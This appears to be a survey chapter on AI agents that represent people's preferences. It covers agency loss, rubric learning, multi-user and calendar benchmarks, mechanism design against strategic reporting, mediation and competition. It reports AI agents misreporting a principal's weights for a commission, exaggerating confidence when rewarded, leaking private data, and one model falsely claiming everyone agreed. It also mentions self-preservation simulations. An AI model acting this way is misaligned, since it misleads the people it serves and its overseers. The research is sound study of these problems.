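Suppose each of the three households sends an AI agent to report its value weights. Household C puts 0.2 on cost, but its agent reports 0.3. The designer adds up the utilities and picks X, which is worth 2 to C, instead of Y, which is worth 5.5. The agent may have misunderstood C, or it may have deliberately misreported C's weight because it gains when X wins, for example if the company that built it earns a commission on that plan. The designer can't tell which happened, because the reported weight is 0.3 in both cases. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* uses the economists' term agency loss for the gap between what someone wanted from an agent and what they got, which is 3.5 points here.

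Better questions would help an agent that misunderstood C, but they wouldn't change the report of an agent that wants X to win. A strategyproof mechanism doesn't solve either problem by itself. It gives C a reason to be honest, but an agent that mistakenly believes C's weight is 0.3 will still report 0.3, and an agent with a commission has its own reasons to misreport.

To separate the two causes, a tester can give the agent C's exact weights, which rules out a misunderstanding. The tester can then change only what the agent gains from its report to see whether that affects what it says.

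### Learning one stakeholder's priorities

*PEARL* (2026) describes how calendar assistants misread their users' priorities. An assistant has to infer from past decisions which commitments matter most to the user, but priorities change over time, and small errors add up to badly spent hours.

Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, tested a system in which one agent learns what a stakeholder wants and passes it on to the agent that does the work. It operates as follows:

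1. A manager agent reads the task and asks the stakeholder a few questions.
2. It writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria in plain language with weights that add up to one.
3. A worker agent receives the rubric and produces several versions of the work.
4. Programs and language models score each version on every criterion, and the manager picks the version with the highest weighted total.

The rubric has the same form as the households' utility formula, with the criteria as values and the checks as the grounding. The stakeholder can read the rubric and change a weight without retraining the agents.

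The manager learned first from example dialogues and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward was higher when its rubric led to work the stakeholder valued, and lower when it asked many or difficult questions. The 175 training tasks and 44 test tasks involved producing files such as spreadsheets and reports. For each task, experts wrote a "true" rubric that defined what a simulated stakeholder wanted. The table shows the average value of the chosen work to that stakeholder.

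| Source of the rubric | One version | Best of eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager trained on example dialogues | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The true rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Without a rubric, the manager chose among the eight versions by its own judgment and did no better than with a single version. More versions helped only when the manager had some information about what the stakeholder valued. With eight versions, the best learned rubrics closed about 70% of the gap between having no rubric and having the true one. Reinforcement learning led to better work on 22 tasks and worse work on 19.

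Real people would probably be harder to learn from. The simulated stakeholder's preferences were already a weighted list of criteria, so a rubric could in principle match them exactly. No rubric of this kind could match the preferences of a household that can't pay its bills unless it saves at least a certain amount. Masters and colleagues also tested only one worker at a time, although they designed the system for several. They warn that the manager could learn criteria that usually accompany good work but aren't what the stakeholder cares about.

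### One assistant for several people

An assistant that serves a group can also misread who wants what, or whose request takes priority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models with simulated colleagues who had different jobs and levels of authority. In one task, the colleagues gave conflicting instructions, such as a chief executive telling the assistant to halt work on a new model while an engineer asked it to continue. In another, the assistant guarded confidential records, such as salaries, from people who falsely claimed to have permission. In the third, it arranged a meeting by asking people when they were free. The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the strongest models.

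| | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which instructions to follow | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Carrying them out | 92.2 | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| Keeping confidential information private | 98.1 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Helping people who have permission | 92.9 | 84.1 | 60.4 |
| Arranging a valid meeting | 80.1 | 69.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no private information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made it look safer than it was. Disagreement between users also caused mistakes, with GPT-5.6 Sol carrying out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

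Arranging meetings was difficult because people didn't always disclose their full availability at once. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when they did and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. An older model, Llama-3-70B, once announced that everyone had agreed after a participant had explicitly objected.

The benchmark supplied the rule that higher authority wins in a conflict. It therefore shows how well an assistant applies the weights it is given for each person, not whether it can combine people's priorities fairly. Another language model played the users in the privacy and meeting tasks, and success at arranging meetings depended on which model played them.

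### A separate agent for each person

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each manage one person's calendar. Five agents had to schedule five meetings, each involving three of the agents, on calendars with 16 slots. To make room for a meeting, an agent might have to move an errand, at a cost that only it could see. In half of the 90 tasks, the costs varied between errands. Each agent knew its own person's costs exactly and had no incentive to lie, so mistakes came from poor coordination.

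The table shows four of the seven models on the tasks with varied costs. Avoidable cost is the extra cost compared with the best schedule. Uneven burden is how far an agent's extra cost was from its group's average. The last column gives an estimate of how much the other agents learned about the person's calendar, measured in calendar slots.

| | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Uneven burden | Information revealed |
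|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

Zou and colleagues found that agents leaked the times people were busy and how hard their events would be to move, but found no case in which an agent revealed the private description of an event, such as a medical appointment. The estimate relies on the agents' own accounts of what they had learned, and Zou and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

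GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little private information but divided the burden unevenly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often than the other models (6.3% compared with 29.2%), so its partners couldn't take them into account. This may be partly because the instructions told agents not to share their cost functions and to describe difficulties only in general terms. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the most even burden, so privacy and fairness don't always conflict. But avoidable cost counts only the meetings that took place, so a model that fails to schedule the difficult ones looks better than it should.

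For comparison, one simple program without a language model has every participant send all of their costs to the organiser, who picks the lowest-cost slot. It scheduled every meeting, with an avoidable cost of 0.32. Another such program, set to protect privacy as strongly as possible, revealed nothing and scheduled only 49% of meetings. When people trust the organiser with their costs, a short list of numbers seems to work better than a conversation between agents. But an agent could exaggerate the cost of every unwanted slot, and Zou and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

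### Agents that exaggerate

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exaggerate their confidence when they benefit from it. It did not study value weights. Six agents each found a document that might help answer a question, and a coordinator selected the two documents whose agents reported the most confidence. The agents ran on two small Qwen models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

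For each of 200 questions, the researchers kept the documents and the agents' initial confidence the same. They then asked the same agents to report their confidence again under different payoffs. This separates strategic reporting from misjudgment, because only the payoff changed.

| What the agent gains | Average rise in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
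| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit if selected | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score was a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honesty, and used the squared error like the earlier rule for road reports. It failed to stop the exaggeration because a small lie barely lowers an agent's expected score. If an agent raises its report by $d$, its expected score falls by $\eta d^2$, where $\eta$ is the weight on the score. With $\eta = 1$, raising the report by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01, so an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating if selection is worth more than that.

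The researchers told the agents what the payoffs were, so the experiment shows that these models pursue a stated reward at the expense of accuracy, but not that they seek influence when nobody offers it. The agents' reports were also unreliable when they had nothing to gain, with second reports differing from their initial confidence by 0.185 on average.

### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy called audited pivot scoring. It has four parts:

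1. The platform deducts the benefit that an agent gets from being selected.
2. It charges the agent for what its participation costs the others, as VCG does.
3. It checks a random sample of all the documents and rewards agents whose selected documents turn out to be useful. It scales up these rewards to make up for the documents it didn't check.
4. It scores the accuracy of the reports it checks, with the same scaling.

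Let $q_i$ be the agent's true confidence, $r_i$ its report, and $x_i(a)$ the value of its place under selection $a$. The agent's expected payoff is then

$$x_i(a)\,q_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j(a)\,r_j - H_i + \eta\,\bar S(r_i; q_i)$$

where $H_i$ is the highest total the others could have reached without the agent, and $\bar S$ is its expected accuracy score. As in VCG, an honest report gives the best result on the first three terms. Only an honest report also maximises $\bar S$, so honesty is the agent's single best choice, whatever the others report.

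In a second experiment, the agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report but didn't tell them which to choose. The table compares ordinary accuracy scoring with the full remedy and a simpler version that uses only the deduction and the accuracy score.

| | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Selection exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy scoring | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
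| Simpler version | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the benefit of selection, since the simpler version did about as well. The extra parts were more useful when agents calculated badly. In simulations where a program chose the reports using noisy payoff estimates, the full remedy reduced wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%. With ordinary scoring, agents strayed further from their initial confidence when they had the tool (0.325) than when they didn't (0.225), which suggests that agents that calculate better may do more harm under a flawed rule.

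The remedy also depends on the platform accurately estimating what selection is worth to an agent. When that estimate was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring produced exactly the right selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler version did so about 15% of the time. Checking only a tenth of the documents keeps the right incentives on average but makes the payments vary at least 15 times as much.

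This approach would be much harder to apply to value weights. The platform can check whether a document was useful, but it has no comparable way to check whether household C's cost weight is 0.2. It also can't deduct a commission it doesn't know about, and Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee.

The VCG charge needs no checking, but the household pays it. If C's agent honestly reports 0.2, C gets Y, pays 3 points and is left with 2.5. If the agent reports 0.3, C gets X, worth 2 points, and pays nothing. C loses half a point, or €5 at the earlier rate of €10 per point. The agent's builder would therefore profit from any commission above €5, even if it compensated C in full.

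### Hiring and supervising agents

Employers have similar problems with employees. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that AI researchers should use the economic theory of such relationships. The theory distinguishes hidden information, which an agent has before it gets the job, from hidden actions, which it takes afterwards. In one example, a mine owner can't see how hard a worker digs but can see whether the worker finds gold, so a bonus for gold gives the worker a reason to dig.

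Some information about an AI agent is hidden from its supervisor. The supervisor hasn't read everything in a worker agent's context window, can't easily interpret its parameters, and may see an explanation that differs from the reasoning behind a decision. The supervisor can respond by testing agents before giving them work, monitoring them, or rewarding them for results. A household could base its agent's reward on how satisfied the household is with its plan after a year, although its satisfaction would also depend on what the other households reported.

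The evidence that AI agents have goals of their own comes partly from simulations in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. That evidence makes it reasonable to worry that an agent might misstate a stakeholder's priorities for its own ends, but it doesn't directly show that agents do so. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a general theory of mechanisms for AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know.

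### Mediating the choice of agents

People also choose which agents represent them, and choices that are best for each person individually can leave everyone worse off. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two parties negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Each party does best with the cheap model, whatever the other does, and the second party adds the tool. Each then gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had used the expensive model without the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

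Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator should influence these choices before the agents meet. It could do so in four ways:

- It can ban some options. Without the tool, the parties get 4.62 and 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second party is slightly worse off.
- It can offer payments. Suppose two parties need to use the same message format but prefer different ones. The mediator can promise each party a large bonus if it uses the first party's preferred format and the other doesn't. Both then do best by using that format, and the mediator never has to pay.
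- It can recommend a choice to each party. In the same example, it could toss a coin between the two formats, which gives both parties the same expected payoff.
- It can decide what to tell people, for example about what users want from an agent.

They also tested mediation on data from a collection of bargaining games between language models. Two people each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them and receive the average payoffs for that pair of models. Without a mediator, their combined payoff is about 0.073. Allowing only certain Gemini models raises it by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving people vouchers if both follow the recommendation, raises it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a third of that gain.

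A mediator can also make things worse. The 11% gain required leaving out one older Gemini model. If people could choose that model, there would be a second equilibrium with a lower total than without intervention. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets may correct themselves and that intervention can discourage innovation. Their calculations also assume that the mediator knows everyone's payoffs, so their proposal doesn't yet solve the problem of private weights. They list mediators that don't know people's preferences as a direction for research.

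### Letting agents vote

*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for recommendations that affect several groups. In its tourism example, a traveller wants a good trip, hotels want guests, and residents want to avoid overcrowding. Each group has at least one agent, which produces a ranked list of suggestions. The agents can't see one another's preference models. A voting rule, such as the Borda count, combines their lists, and the system explains the result to the traveller.

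When agents negotiate in conversation, those that speak first or most fluently can dominate. Voting could prevent some of these problems. According to Forster and colleagues, an earlier study by Uchoa and colleagues found that mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a formal rule tended to produce more total utility. That study tested only one formal rule, however, and other voting rules might give quite different results.

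Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. It would still have the weaknesses of voting described earlier. Because a group can have several agents, the designer would also have to set person weights for groups instead of agents.

### Competition between imperfect agents

A household might get good advice even if no available agent shares its priorities. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AI systems, each built by a company with its own aims. They assume that the user's utility is close to a positive combination of the companies' utilities:

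$$u_{\text{user}} \approx \sum_i w_i\, U_i + c, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Here $U_i$ is company $i$'s utility and $c$ is a constant. For example, suppose household C is choosing a plan for its own flat, and its actual cost weight is 0.2. One company's agent acts as if the weight were 0.1, and another's as if it were 0.5. Combining three parts of the first with one part of the second gives 0.2. If the agents acted as if the weight were 0.3 and 0.5, no positive combination would work, because both would be wrong in the same direction.

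Competition helps because anything that improves the combination must improve at least one company's utility. Suppose C would be better off with plan Z than with plan Y. At least one company must then also prefer Z, so it gains by offering advice that leads C to Z. Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria between companies:

1. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best decision, the user also makes that decision in every equilibrium.
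2. If the user reports honestly and sometimes makes mistakes, the user still does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that such an AI could teach the user roughly what each option is worth.
3. If the user tests every AI and then relies only on the best one, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, without further assumptions about what the user and the AIs know.

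They tested the condition on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion polls. In all three, a combination of language models matched the target preferences substantially better than the best single model. Only the size of the improvement is informative, because a combination can't fit worse than the best model when all the weight could go to that model. They also simulated the competition in which a user picks the best AI, and users did at least as well as the theory predicted.

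The condition is plausible for some biases. In their medical example, each drug company sponsors an AI that slightly favours its own drugs, and these biases cancel out if every company takes part. The condition is less plausible for mistakes that the agents share. If all the available agents underrate carbon savings because costs are easier to measure, competition between them won't correct the error.

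The theory also requires companies to commit to how their systems will behave, so an AI can't give good advice during the test and worse advice later. The user must be able to judge which AI serves them best, which is hard for someone unsure of their own priorities. Competition could give each of the three households an agent that represents it well, but those agents would still disagree about which plan to choose for the building.
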